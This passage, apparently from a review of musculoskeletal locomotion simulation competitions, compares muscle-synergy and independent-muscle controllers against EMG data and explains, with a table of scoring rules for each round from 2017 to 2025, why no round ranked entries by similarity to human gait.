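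Limiting how the controller uses its muscles may help more. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026) compared two controllers walking at 1.2 metres per second. One set every muscle independently, and its correlations with EMG fell outside the range of variation between people for five of eight leg muscles. The other controller excited muscles in groups, and its correlations stayed within that range for all eight. If the groups came from recordings of people, though, they already contained some of the timing that the test measured.

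These studies suggest that a well-chosen reward or a set of recordings can make the skeleton move much like a person's, at least in steady walking. Human-like muscle activity is harder to obtain. The closest match, the 0.97 that Wei and colleagues report, came from training the controller directly on EMG.

### Why no round ranked entries by realism

None of the six rounds ranked entries by comparing them with human data. The scoring rules included terms that favoured easier or safer movement, but most of these had little influence.

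| Year | Main basis of the ranking | Nearest thing to a realism term |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Distance | Ligament strain, with almost no weight |
| 2018 | Following a commanded velocity | Effort, at most 19 of 10,000 points |
| 2019 | Staying up, stepping at the target velocity and reaching goals | Effort, at most 550 of 1,500 points |
| 2023 | Catching or evading an opponent | None in the published results |
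| 2024 | Distance | Joint strain and muscle activation, as tie-breaks |
| 2025 | Goals scored | Effort, between teams with similar success rates |

The 2019 organisers did the most to encourage natural movement. Song and colleagues refined the score, modelling it on objectives that had produced human-like walking in earlier simulations. The score rewarded conditions under which human gaits might emerge, but a controller that side-stepped could still finish second. The 2024 Physiology Award did not affect the main ranking.

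The organisers do not appear to have explained why they left similarity to human gait out of the scores, but their 2017 ban on recordings suggests one reason. If the score had rewarded human joint angles, entrants would have trained for them, and a human-like gait would no longer have been evidence for the conjecture.

Later tasks also lacked an obvious human reference. One had a model without arms take a penalty kick, and no recordings exist of a person doing this. Another gave the model a prosthesis, so it should not move like someone with two healthy legs.

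Ranking by muscle activity would have been even less reliable. Among the controllers He and colleagues tested, the one for the 700-muscle body had the highest unshifted correlation with one EMG dataset and the lowest with the other, so the ranking would have depended on the dataset.
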